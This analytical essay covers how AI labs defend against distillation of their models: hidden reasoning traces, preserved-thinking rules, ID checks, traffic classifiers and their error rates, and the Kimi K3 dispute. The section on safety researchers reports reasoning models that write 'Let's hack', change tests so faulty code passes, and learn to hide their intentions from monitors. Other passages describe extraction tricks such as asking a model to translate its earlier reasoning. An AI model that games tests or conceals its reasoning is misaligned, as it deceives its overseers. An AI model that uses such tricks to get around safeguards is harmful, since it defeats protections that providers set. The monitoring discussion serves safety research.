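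It would be a mistake to conclude that the teacher's answers hardly matter. Reinforcement learning has its own weakness, which is that it learns nothing from a problem the student always fails. If all 16 attempts score zero, each one equals the average, and every advantage is zero. When the student solves a problem with probability *s* on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is

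$$1 - (1 - s)^{16}$$

Only about 1.6% of such problems give the student anything to learn from at *s* = 0.1%, compared with 56% at *s* = 5%. If a few thousand answers from a stronger model raise the student's success rate from 0.1% to 5%, the same computing power yields about 35 times as many useful problems. The student will still learn most of its skill from its own attempts, as Beren argues, but without those answers it might have taken far longer to begin. Lambert writes in Interconnects that taking data from the leading model can bring very large gains in an area where a lab has not yet built its own training.

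### The teacher as grader

A distiller can partly avoid the limit on teacher-written text by having the teacher grade the student's attempts and using those grades as the reward in reinforcement learning. The training then follows the formula above exactly, because the student produces the attempts. LawAI lists using frontier models as judges in reinforcement learning as one of the current meanings of distillation.

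A grade is a single number, so it gives the student model far less information per request than a worked solution would. But it applies to something the student did, so it can correct a fault that no demonstration would have addressed.

Using Claude to grade attempts during training takes many requests. With 16 attempts per question, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have covered fewer than 10,000 questions, even if all of them had been used for grading. Live grading also needs a steady, fast connection, and Lambert considers it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek trained this way, because its access was spread over so many accounts. It would be easier to collect verdicts first and train a reward model on them, as DeepSeek did with verdicts from its own V3. The lab could then grade any number of attempts without querying Claude.

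The teacher can also write the problems. Anthropic says that some campaigns aimed to generate the tens of thousands of different tasks that reinforcement learning requires. A good task for a coding agent needs a realistic program, a fault and a reliable check, which take people a long time to produce. The distiller still has to pay for the student's attempts at these tasks.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the best test of these arguments so far, because it came close to the American frontier soon after the model it supposedly copied was launched. Moonshot announced K3 on July 16, 2026, 37 days after Claude Fable 5, and released its weights on July 26, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

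American officials made their accusation within a week of the announcement. On July 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones (Fedasiuk, 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). The next day, Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot of targeting Fable 5 through large-scale distillation (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers quickly objected that there was no evidence for the charge (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

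A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text, and a student model trained on that text can pick it up. If the government published a clear case of this in K3, that would be good evidence that K3 had trained on outputs from American models. It wouldn't show how much those outputs helped or how they got into the training data, since they also circulate on the web.

The dates rule out the strongest version of the claim. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and pretraining a model of that size takes months, so Fable's answers could have been used only near the end of training. *Kimi K3*, a set of independent research notes, lists the later stages. Moonshot fine-tuned the model on examples, then used reinforcement learning to produce nine specialists, each for a particular field and level of reasoning effort. It combined them by having the final model learn from the specialists' judgements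 of its own text. Fable's answers would have been most useful during fine-tuning. In 37 days, Moonshot would have had to collect and filter the answers, then either repeat much of the training that followed fine-tuning or add the answers in a short final round.

Older Claude models are a more plausible source. Moonshot had collected 3.4 million exchanges by February, well in time for K3, and some of the 23 million it collected between May and July may also have come early enough.

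Moonshot's own explanation is mostly about engineering. Its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), says that changes to the model's design and better training and data recipes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor at turning computing power into ability. One design change reduces the computation needed to process very long texts. Another, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, lets each layer of the network draw selectively on earlier layers. Moonshot also used reinforcement learning on a very large scale. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, says that K3 was trained in 51 million small simulated computers.

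Outsiders can verify part of this account because the model is published. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* reports that the model's files show the new design in 69 of 93 layers. A lab can't learn such a design from a competitor's answers. But "data recipes" could mean almost anything, including answers from Claude, and a lab can do good engineering and also copy.

Comparisons of K3 with American models give an uneven picture. In tests of office work, it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on one and second only to Fable 5 on another, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) compared it with Fable 5.1, a slightly later version, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on programming:

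| Test | Kimi K3 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 44.2% | 50.9% | 47.5% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 67.4% | 72.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 91.4% | 88.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 55.8% | 37.3% |

K3 is close to Fable on three of these tests and far behind on Terminal-Bench 4, the hardest of the four for both K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* likewise reports that K3 rivalled the best Western models on popular benchmarks but lagged far behind in mathematics and in an independent British test of cyber skills. The weakness in mathematics must be in difficult problems, since K3 solved 28 of 30 competition problems in *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026).

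The Decoder suggests that these gaps could be a sign of distillation. This is reasonable because a student model that learns from examples should do best on similar tasks. Moonshot's requests to Claude concentrated on coding, tool use and data analysis, which are close to K3's strengths. Fable's cyber safeguards would have made hacking skills harder to copy.

Other models show the same pattern, however. When Cognition replaced its FrontierCode test with a harder version in October, almost everyone's scores fell. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives both sets of results, including those for SWE-2, which Cognition made by giving K3 further training:

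| Model | Old test | New test | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 55% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 52% |
| SWE-2 (based on Kimi K3) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 48% |

SWE-2 fell furthest, but Google's Gemini did only a little better. Musk has admitted that xAI, which makes Grok, partly distilled OpenAI's models, but nobody has made a similar case against Google. A steep fall on new, harder problems may simply mean that a lab concentrated on the skills that well-known benchmarks measure. Interconnects says that Chinese labs' approach to benchmarks makes them look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are.

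K3's lead over other Chinese models also has more than one possible explanation. *Reasoning is topologically simple* lists K3 at 157.4 on an index that combines many benchmarks, against 155.1 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max. Yet Anthropic attributes over six times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Moonshot for the same three months. If the amount of copying determined a model's quality, Alibaba's should have been ahead. Moonshot may have chosen its data better, but its engineering probably contributed too. Fedasiuk, who favours sanctions against fraudulent distillers, also concludes that stopping them would slow Chinese progress without ending it.

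K3 probably benefited from Claude's answers, mainly those of models older than Fable 5. The public evidence doesn't support the claim that K3's abilities come mainly from Fable.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Moonshot could find out how much Claude contributed by repeating K3's later training from the same pretrained model with three sets of data:

| Version | Training examples and grades |
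|---|---|
| A | Everything Moonshot actually used |
| B | The same, with Moonshot's own models replacing Fable 5 |
| C | The same, with Moonshot's own models replacing every Claude model |

The difference between A and B would be Fable's contribution, and the difference between B and C would be the older Claude models' contribution. All three versions would need the same prompts and the same computing power for reinforcement learning, or other advantages could be mistaken for Claude's effect. Moonshot would also need to train each version several times, because results vary from run to run, and test them on problems written after the training ended. Some of those problems should come from subjects that Moonshot never asked Claude about. A gain there would mean that general ability had passed to K3, as Anthropic believes can happen.

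Moonshot has no obvious reason to run this experiment, and nobody else has its data. Anthropic could run a close substitute by repeating its October comparison with two changes. It would use another company's open-weight model as the student, and it would add a version of the student that never sees Opus's answers. Anthropic could then keep training that version with reinforcement learning until it matched the one that had learned from Opus. The extra time would measure the benefit of learning from Opus in months of lead, which matters more to a lab's profit than benchmark points. A delay of two or three weeks would support Lambert and Beren, and one of six months would support the labs.

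## What labs have stopped showing and selling

OpenAI began hiding its models' reasoning in September 2024, two years before Anthropic published a measurement of how much that reasoning helps a copier. Google and Anthropic followed in 2025. Labs have since started checking who their customers are and turning some away, and Anthropic kept one finished model off general sale. Fear of distillation explains some of these decisions, but the labs have also cited hacking, privacy and convenience for users, and scarce computing power may also have contributed.

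### OpenAI's reasons for hiding o1's reasoning

People who used o1 in ChatGPT saw a model-written summary of its reasoning trace. Developers who used the API saw neither the trace nor the summary, although they paid for every token of the trace, according to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*.

*Learning to reason with LLMs*, OpenAI's announcement of o1, gave three reasons for hiding the model's reasoning traces: user experience, competitive advantage, and the chance to monitor the model by reading its thoughts. It explained only the last at length. OpenAI wanted to look for signs that a model was manipulating a user, for example. For this to work, the model had to write its thoughts freely, so OpenAI couldn't train the trace to follow its content rules. The trace might then contain things OpenAI didn't want the public to see. This is a reason to hide traces from ordinary users, though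 not from researchers, and it would hold even if OpenAI had no competitors.

The software developer Simon Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train models on o1's reasoning trace. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison (2024) called hiding the trace a big step backwards for people who build on these models, because they could no longer see how the model had handled a complex prompt. OpenAI admitted that hiding the trace had disadvantages and tried to make up for them by teaching o1 to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer. This also gives those ideas to anyone distilling the model from its answers.

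### Anthropic and Google show theirs, then stop

Anthropic, by contrast, at first showed users its model's raw reasoning. It released Claude 3.7 Sonnet this way in February 2025, a month after R1 set off the dispute about copying. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) explained that seeing the reasoning would help users check answers. The company's researchers had also found possible signs of deception by comparing a model's reasoning with its answers.

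Anthropic also listed several drawbacks. The reasoning sounded impersonal, might not reflect how the model reached its answer, and could help people get past its safeguards. A model might also learn to hide its thoughts if it found out in training that people would read them. Anthropic didn't mention distillation, and it encrypted only rare passages on dangerous subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks.

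The policy lasted less than three months, until Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025 and began using a smaller model to summarise long traces. Anthropic said that only about 5% of traces needed summarising and that users would see most of the others in full. Those 5% were probably the most useful to a distiller, since long traces tend to come from hard problems.

Anthropic made the change to "preserve visibility for users while better securing our models", according to Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025). "Securing" could mean protecting against copying or misuse. But customers who needed the raw text could ask Anthropic's sales team for access, and Amazon's cloud customers could ask their account team, according to AWS's *Extended thinking*. Anthropic was apparently more worried about who read the traces than about their content, which fits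 a fear of copying.

Around the same time, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw reasoning with summaries in AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models. Developers called this a "massive regression". One said they now had to guess why the model had failed, according to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*.

Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, answered them in the forum thread *Massive Regression*. He wrote that very few people read the raw thoughts in the Gemini app, so summaries made a better product there. He accepted that developers had good uses for the raw text and said Google could explore bringing it back to AI Studio.

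Kilpatrick didn't mention distillation either, but he did say Google had removed raw thoughts from its API some months earlier and left them in AI Studio for developers. A distiller needs to collect text in bulk, which is much easier through an API than through a website. *s1* had also recently used a thousand of Google's traces to train a strong mathematics model. This evidence is circumstantial, but Kilpatrick's point about the Gemini app doesn't explain why Google withdrew the traces from developers.

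By February 2026 the industry was more open about the connection. The Frontier Model Forum described the collection of reasoning traces as one of the most urgent forms of distillation. Customers' view of the reasoning had narrowed like this:

| Model | Release | What customers could see |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | September 2024 | A summary in ChatGPT, nothing through the API |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Almost all of the raw text |
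| Claude 4 | May 2025 | Most traces in full, with summaries of long ones |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | A summary if the customer's software requests it |

No setting in Claude's API now returns the raw text of the model's reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. Customers still pay for all of it, whether they see a summary or nothing. Leaving out the summary also has the ordinary benefit of starting the answer sooner. If a customer asks Claude to write its reasoning into the answer instead, several recent models may refuse, and since September 24 Anthropic has charged for such refusals. These limits seem to withhold something valuable from distillers. In a later Anthropic experiment, a student model scored 80.4% when trained on full reasoning and 71.8% when trained on summaries.

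### Preserved thinking

A customer's software sends Claude's encrypted reasoning back with each later request so that Claude can continue from it. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, August 2026) reports recovering hidden reasoning from the commercial APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Anthropic's "preserved thinking" policy requires customers to return each reasoning record with the conversation that produced it. The API rejects the request if the customer has changed the instructions, the tools or any message before the record. Anthropic says in a customer notice, *Preserved thinking*, that distillers commonly altered conversations to extract the reasoning. On some models, only the account that created a record, or a linked account, can use it.

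| Model | Accounts whose records must match the conversation | Record tied to the account |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | All | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Those created since August 31, 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 | Those created since August 31, 2026 | No |

The rules also cover customers who buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. People who use Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Code, don't have to change anything.

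Developers who build their own software may have to rewrite part of it. Many programs shorten a long conversation by replacing the early messages with a summary, and Anthropic thinks this is the most common reason a program will need changes. Other programs insert reminders into earlier messages or change the available tools partway through a task. Anthropic offers replacements for these methods, but some of the replacements are still in beta.

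A developer can also let the API discard the reasoning whenever the conversation has changed. Claude then continues without it and may have to work things out again. Fable 5.2's output costs $40 per million tokens, so repeating 20,000 tokens of reasoning would cost 80 cents, or an extra $800 a day for a business where this happens a thousand times daily. Anthropic therefore recommends discarding only as a temporary measure.

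Switching models can cause a similar problem. Opus 5.5 can't read Fable 5.1's reasoning, so a developer who moves a task from Fable to Opus to save money loses that reasoning while Opus is doing the work, according to Anthropic's developer guide, also called *Preserved thinking*. Developers who remove a password from a conversation must also delete all the reasoning that follows it. However, leaving a conversation unchanged lets the API reuse earlier processing, which makes requests faster and cheaper.

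Preserved thinking may also tie customers to Anthropic. A program that shortens conversations with its own code can work with any lab's model, but one that relies on Anthropic's replacement for that code is harder to move to another lab. In Teece's terms, a measure to prevent copying would also strengthen a complementary asset. Anthropic hasn't given this as a reason, and the change burdens honest developers either way.

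### Checking who the customer is

In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to provide a government-issued ID to use its most advanced models through the API. Each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said the rule was meant to reduce unsafe use, according to Singh (2025). Outlook Business' *OpenAI to Require ID Verification for Businesses to Access Future AI Models* also linked the rule to intellectual property theft and the investigation of DeepSeek.

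Customers' reports support the second explanation. In the forum thread *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a developer reported that unverified accounts in the lower usage tiers couldn't use OpenAI's reasoning model o3, while those in the top two tiers could use it but received no reasoning summaries. If OpenAI had worried only about dangerous answers, it would have had little reason to supply the answers and withhold the summaries, which are more useful to a distiller. But OpenAI also required verification for a new image model, where fake pictures are a more obvious concern than copied reasoning.

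OpenAI's current verification rules are stricter than its 2025 rule. Under *API Organization Verification*, an individual can verify only one account or organisation. OpenAI may also ask businesses for tax or registration numbers, which it can check against official records. A distiller who wanted to verify 25,000 accounts in a year, about as many as Alibaba allegedly used at Anthropic, would need about 6,000 IDs under the 2025 rule and 25,000 under the current one. Identity checks make a large campaign more expensive, though stolen documents could get round them. The checks also can't stop a verified customer from reselling access.

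In February 2026, Anthropic also announced stricter verification of educational and research accounts, which distillers had exploited. In October it gave resellers of Claude a way to identify the end customer behind each request. Anthropic can then ban one customer without cutting off the whole reseller, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. This helps honest resellers, but a reseller that exists to hide its customers won't report them truthfully.

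Anthropic also refuses customers because of who owns them. It already excluded customers in China, but Chinese companies could still buy access through foreign subsidiaries. In September 2025 it closed that gap by banning companies anywhere that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or another unsupported region. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data with the security services, and that they could use Claude to improve their own models, including by distillation.

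The campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026 happened despite this ban. If Anthropic sold to Chinese labs directly, it could see who was asking and set limits, but it would also help competitors and give up its security argument. The ban also excludes Chinese-owned businesses that have no interest in training a model. LawAI argues that policy should focus on illegitimate access to models, because broader rules against distillation could harm Americans and distort competition.

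### Claude Mythos Preview and the question of motive

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to help them secure their own software. It called the programme Project Glasswing and said it had restricted the model because of a leap in hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) partly supports this claim. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less certain gain in finding them.

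The restriction also made Mythos Preview harder to distil, but Anthropic's later releases suggest that this was a side effect. In June it put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. In November it launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 together, with the same capabilities and price, but sold Mythos only to organisations it had verified. A distiller can learn general reasoning from Fable, so restricting Mythos mainly protects the skills that Fable's safeguards block.

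A shortage of computing power doesn't explain the November restriction either, because Anthropic sells Fable widely at the same price. A shortage is harder to rule out in April, when Anthropic had no similar model on general sale.

OpenAI's initial limit on access to o1-preview looks more like rationing than a defence against distillation. According to Willison, OpenAI at first restricted API access to customers who had spent at least $1,000. A distiller would expect to spend far more than that, so the limit was a poor defence against copying. OpenAI may have wanted to keep demand down because o1-preview could take several minutes to answer.

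Privacy and distillation are harder to separate in preserved thinking, because Anthropic gives both as reasons for tying reasoning to an account. Reasoning can contain private information, which a customer might expose by sharing a transcript without knowing what the encrypted part holds. The rule also stops a banned distiller from moving its collected transcripts to a new account.

The rule covers Haiku 5.5, a small model built for speed, but not the more powerful Fable 5.1. Anthropic would probably have protected its most capable models first if distillation were its only concern. However, all the covered models came out after September 27, so the difference may only reflect when the protection was ready. Distillation was clearly the main reason for requiring that records match their conversations. Anthropic applied that requirement first to new accounts because it saw the most distillation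 there, although customers with older accounts need privacy just as much.

Internal documents from before each decision would be the best evidence of motive, since they would show which risks staff discussed and which alternatives they rejected. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it considered the risk of being copied when it chose which capabilities to include in its models, but it named none that it had left out. A list of delayed or withdrawn features, with the reason for each, would show outsiders how much this process affects customers.

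How a lab treats its old models could also help outsiders work out why it hides reasoning traces. A rival that has caught up can learn little from an outdated model's traces, but any dangerous passages in them are just as dangerous as before. A lab could therefore publish its retired models' traces if it worried only about copying, but would keep them hidden if it worried about their content. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026 and lets researchers apply for continued access to it. If Anthropic also gave them the model's raw reasoning, that would be good evidence that it hides newer traces mainly to prevent copying.

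### What safety researchers lose

Safety researchers want to read traces because models sometimes write down their intention to cheat. While training a reasoning model, OpenAI found examples as plain as "Let's hack", and a second model could flag them automatically. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and answers. For example, a coding agent asked to repair a program might instead change the test so that the faulty program passes. The final code may look like an honest mistake, while the trace may show the agent did it on purpose.

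OpenAI also found that training a model on what it writes in its reasoning trace can teach it to hide its intentions while still misbehaving. This strengthens the company's original case for keeping traces secret, because a lab that published them would be under pressure to make them presentable. But secrecy means that outsiders have to trust the lab to do the monitoring.

A reasoning trace that looks harmless doesn't prove that a model is behaving well. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models' decisions very often depend on factors that don't appear in their reasoning, so reading the reasoning of models at that time couldn't support a strong argument that they were safe. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, doubts that traces explain how a model works at all. He told VentureBeat that most users can't make sense of the raw text, and that DeepSeek's R1 produced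 30 pages of "pseudo-English" for one simple planning problem.

Kambhampati and his co-authors also cite experiments in which models learned equally well from false reasoning, as long as the final results were correct. If that holds for leading models, hiding the true reasoning would protect against copying less than labs hope. Anthropic's experiment didn't test false reasoning. Kambhampati still thinks raw traces are useful to competitors, so he doesn't dismiss the commercial motive for hiding them.

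Summaries keep some of the trace's value for ordinary users. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, and a short account is easier to read than thousands of words of false starts. But a different model writes the summaries and may leave out the one line in which Claude considered cheating. A researcher who finds nothing suspicious can't tell whether the trace was clean or the summary was incomplete. In the Gemini thread, someone replying on Google's behalf conceded that its summaries lacked the depth developers needed to debug prompts and check the model's assumptions.

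A lab could measure this loss by collecting runs in which it knows the model cheated and giving a monitor three versions of each. With invented figures for 200 such runs, the results might look like this:

| What the monitor reads | Cases caught |
|---|---|
| Actions and answers only | 90 |
| Actions, answers and summaries | 110 |
| Actions, answers and raw reasoning | 160 |

The raw reasoning helps the monitor catch 70 more cases, and the summaries help it catch only 20 of those, or 29%. If the real figure were close to 100%, outside researchers could do most of their work with summaries, but if it were low, customers and researchers couldn't properly check these models for themselves.

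Researchers can still study the raw reasoning of open-weight models such as R1. That helps with general questions about reasoning models, but it can't show whether Claude or GPT is misbehaving. VentureBeat suggested that businesses might choose open models because their reasoning is visible, so a lab that hides its traces to stop competitors from copying them could lose customers to those competitors.

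### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let some outsiders work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared the six to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

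OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). It made agreements with METR, with Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and with Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work internally. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

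These arrangements could make up for an important part of what outsiders lost to secrecy. An evaluator with access to raw reasoning can check whether a lab's monitoring works and whether its summaries are accurate. Evaluators can also see models before release, which customers never could, even with full traces. The benefit depends on whether the agreements include the traces and, at OpenAI, on whether the agreed scope covers the questions evaluators most want to ask.

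Even with full access, a few evaluators can't replace thousands of developers who use a model for different work and notice different faults. The lab can also withdraw that access. Other researchers can't repeat an evaluator's analysis without the same material, and they can't know what a redaction removed. A university group that wants to test a new method of reading traces still has to either use an open-weight model or persuade a lab to cooperate.

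Redactions matter most when the evidence for a finding is in the model's reasoning. If a lab removed quoted traces as confidential, readers would see the evaluator's conclusion but have no way to judge it. Fear of distillation is a weak reason to remove them. A safety report might quote twenty short passages, which would be almost useless as training data, since even *s1* needed a thousand complete traces.

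## Logging, detection and altered answers

Hiding a model's reasoning makes each answer less useful to a distiller, but it doesn't stop anyone from sending requests, so providers also search their traffic for signs that a customer is collecting training data. If they find some, they can ban the account, pass its requests to a weaker model, or secretly give it worse answers. Any of these measures will sometimes affect honest customers.

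### Patterns in the traffic

A single distillation request can look ordinary, so providers compare many requests. Anthropic looks for very large numbers of requests on a few subjects, repetitive wording, and a close match with the skills most valuable for training. Exact repetition is the easiest to find. Alibaba added the same instruction to its requests, and a simple text search could have found it. When distillers vary their wording, the provider needs a distillation classifier, a system that judges whether someone is sending requests to collect training data.

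Timing and payments can also reveal a distillation campaign. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. DeepSeek had apparently spread the work across accounts to get faster service and avoid attention, but unrelated customers don't normally start and stop together. Anthropic has also built "behavioral fingerprinting" systems to recognise distillation in its API traffic. Such systems generally look for shared habits, such as active hours or software settings, among supposedly unrelated accounts.

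The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend comparing each customer's usage with their subscription. They say Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, which costs less than paying for each request. One person on a flat-rate subscription usually stops to eat and sleep, while a shared account can run near its limit all day. The agencies also suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can. But a programmer who leaves several coding agents running overnight produces a similar pattern, so heavy use is a better reason to investigate an account than to ban it.

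### Linking accounts

Usage limits don't catch a distiller who has enough accounts. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gives the number of accounts for several campaigns, and the load on each account varied enormously:

| Campaign | Accounts | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | over 3,500 | about 850 |
| Zhipu's extraction of reasoning | 273 | about 280 |
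| Xiaomi | over 1,500 | about 13 |
| Moonshot's relay of customers' requests | 5,380 | about 6 |

Six requests a day is light use even for a student, but 5,380 accounts need email addresses, payment cards and internet connections that are hard to make look unrelated. Alibaba's first pool of accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. Many honest people use one of these, but thousands of accounts using all three are much more suspicious.

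Anthropic tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation before it acts, because a proxy reseller can replace any single account. Waiting lets the distiller collect more data, but it can also be informative, as when Anthropic watched MiniMax's campaign from data collection to the model's launch.

According to Anthropic, proxy resellers often use API keys stolen from legitimate companies, so banning a suspicious account can cut off a business that never sent the requests. Anthropic can instead require the account holder to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. This gives a company whose key was stolen a chance to explain, but it is little help to a user who wants to stay anonymous.

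### Sharing between companies

A distiller who uses several American models leaves only part of the evidence with each provider. The agencies therefore recommend that model developers, cloud platforms and the services that resell many models under one account compare what they have seen. Anthropic already does this to some extent, and other companies' observations helped confirm some of its February attributions.

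Sharing is especially useful because distillers use the same intermediaries. Some of the fraudulent accounts in Alibaba's campaign also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a company that identified the reseller behind one campaign could find the other two. The White House planned in April to tell American AI companies about foreign distillation attempts and help them coordinate, according to ASIS's *Distillation AI Systems*.

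Sharing indicators also spreads mistakes. If one lab wrongly lists a customer's network address as part of a campaign, that customer could lose access to several models at once and struggle to learn which company made the error. A shared list therefore needs a way to remove entries.

### Anthropic's October results

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its new defences had reduced the amount of reasoning that distillers could collect. It estimated that the number of reasoning tokens they extracted was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before" (Reuters, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks*, 2026), but called this early evidence.

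The defences included preserved thinking, which stops customers from altering a conversation to make Claude reveal its reasoning, and a new distillation classifier. 许 reports that the classifier wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 1,000 legitimate requests. That is close to the rate for Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons. The classifier has blocked several new tricks, such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

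The classifier works in two stages. Anthropic hasn't published its design in detail, but *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a two-stage system that the company built to stop people from getting around Claude's safety rules. In that system, a probe that uses little compute checks the model's internal activity on every request and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which examines both sides of the conversation. The whole system adds about 1% to computing costs. Two stages can also reduce false alarms. If the first wrongly flags 2% of honest requests and the second clears 95% of those, only 0.1% of honest requests stay flagged.

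Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the 90 to 99% estimate would be too high if some distillers had switched to methods it hasn't noticed. The estimate also covers only reasoning, and distillers can still collect summaries and final answers.

The remaining exchanges could also be enough to train a useful student model. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would shrink to 15 million after a 90% cut and 1.5 million after a 99% cut. DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples to distil R1 into smaller models. Anthropic said in September that its research had found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, though it didn't say how many fewer. A 99% cut would hurt a distiller much more than a 90% cut, but Anthropic's estimate is too wide to show which figure is more accurate.

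### Charging for blocked requests

Anthropic also tries to discourage repeated attempts to extract reasoning. It sets stricter usage limits for accounts that keep trying, and on September 24 it resumed charging for requests that its safeguards block, but only when the safeguard's false positive rate is below 0.1%.

One lab that Anthropic caught had sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign. If Anthropic had blocked all 12,000 and charged 5 cents for each, the experiment would have cost about $600, too little for a serious competitor to notice. At the same rate, a distiller who sent 3 million requests a day and had them all blocked would pay $150,000 a day. The charge therefore discourages large-scale persistence more than experiments. It discourages neither when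 the distiller uses a stolen card or API key, because someone else gets the bill.

Anthropic says that turning away distillers has cost it meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens. At an assumed average price of $10 per million tokens, each trillion would bring in $10 million. This gives labs some financial reason to tolerate distillers, even though the distilled models can later compete with their own. Anthropic acknowledges this incentive and wants other developers and platforms to adopt similar defences, since distillers can otherwise move to a less protected model.

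### Why most flags can be wrong

A false positive rate of 0.1% sounds very low, but the reliability of a flag also depends on how common distillation is. Let *r* be the share of requests that are distillation, *d* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* its false positive rate. Then:

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{dr}{dr + f(1-r)}$$

The table shows the result for a million requests if the classifier catches an assumed 90% of distillation requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

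| Distillation's share of traffic | Distillation requests flagged | Honest requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

In the first row, the classifier flags about eleven honest requests for every one from a distiller. Its error rate is the same in every row, and only the amount of distillation changes. If a provider drives most distillers away, its flags will therefore become less reliable. If nine in ten distillation requests disappear, a provider in the second row moves to the first, and the share of correct flags falls from 47% to 8%.

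Heavy users are also more likely to run into an error. A coding agent might send 200 requests to finish one task. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 18\%$$

In practice, errors tend to affect the same people, so most users would see fewer than this and a few would see many more. For example, a mathematics teacher who always asks for every step might trigger the classifier repeatedly. Anthropic admits that it blocks a small share of legitimate requests and charges for them.

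### Judging accounts over time

Looking at an account's whole history makes these mistakes much less common. In 1,000 requests, the same classifier would flag about one from an honest account and about 900 from an account used only for distillation.

A provider can still detect a distiller who hides among ordinary traffic. If only 10 of an account's 1,000 requests are distillation, the classifier should flag about 10 requests, of which about 9 are distillation and one is a false alarm. If errors are independent, fewer than one honest account in a million would get that many flags. The provider can therefore spare nearly all honest customers by acting only on accounts with more than two flags.

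Relying on repeated flags isn't foolproof, as the example of the mathematics teacher shows. When the same habit causes every flag, ten flags are little better evidence than one, so the provider needs a different kind of evidence before it bans anyone. Shared payment details or coordinated timing would help, because teaching style doesn't affect them.

Distillers can also keep each account's history short. Each of Moonshot's 5,380 accounts relayed only about 56 requests in ten days, which gives a classifier little evidence about any one account. Once a provider links the accounts, it can judge all 300,000 requests together.

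### What providers keep, and whom they identify

To judge an account over time, a provider has to keep some record of what the account did. The most private arrangement is a zero-retention contract, in which the provider promises not to store a customer's requests and answers after responding. The provider could still run a classifier on each request as it arrived and keep only the score, the time and the payment details, which would be enough to count an account's flagged requests. But if investigators later discovered a new extraction technique, they couldn't search old requests for it.

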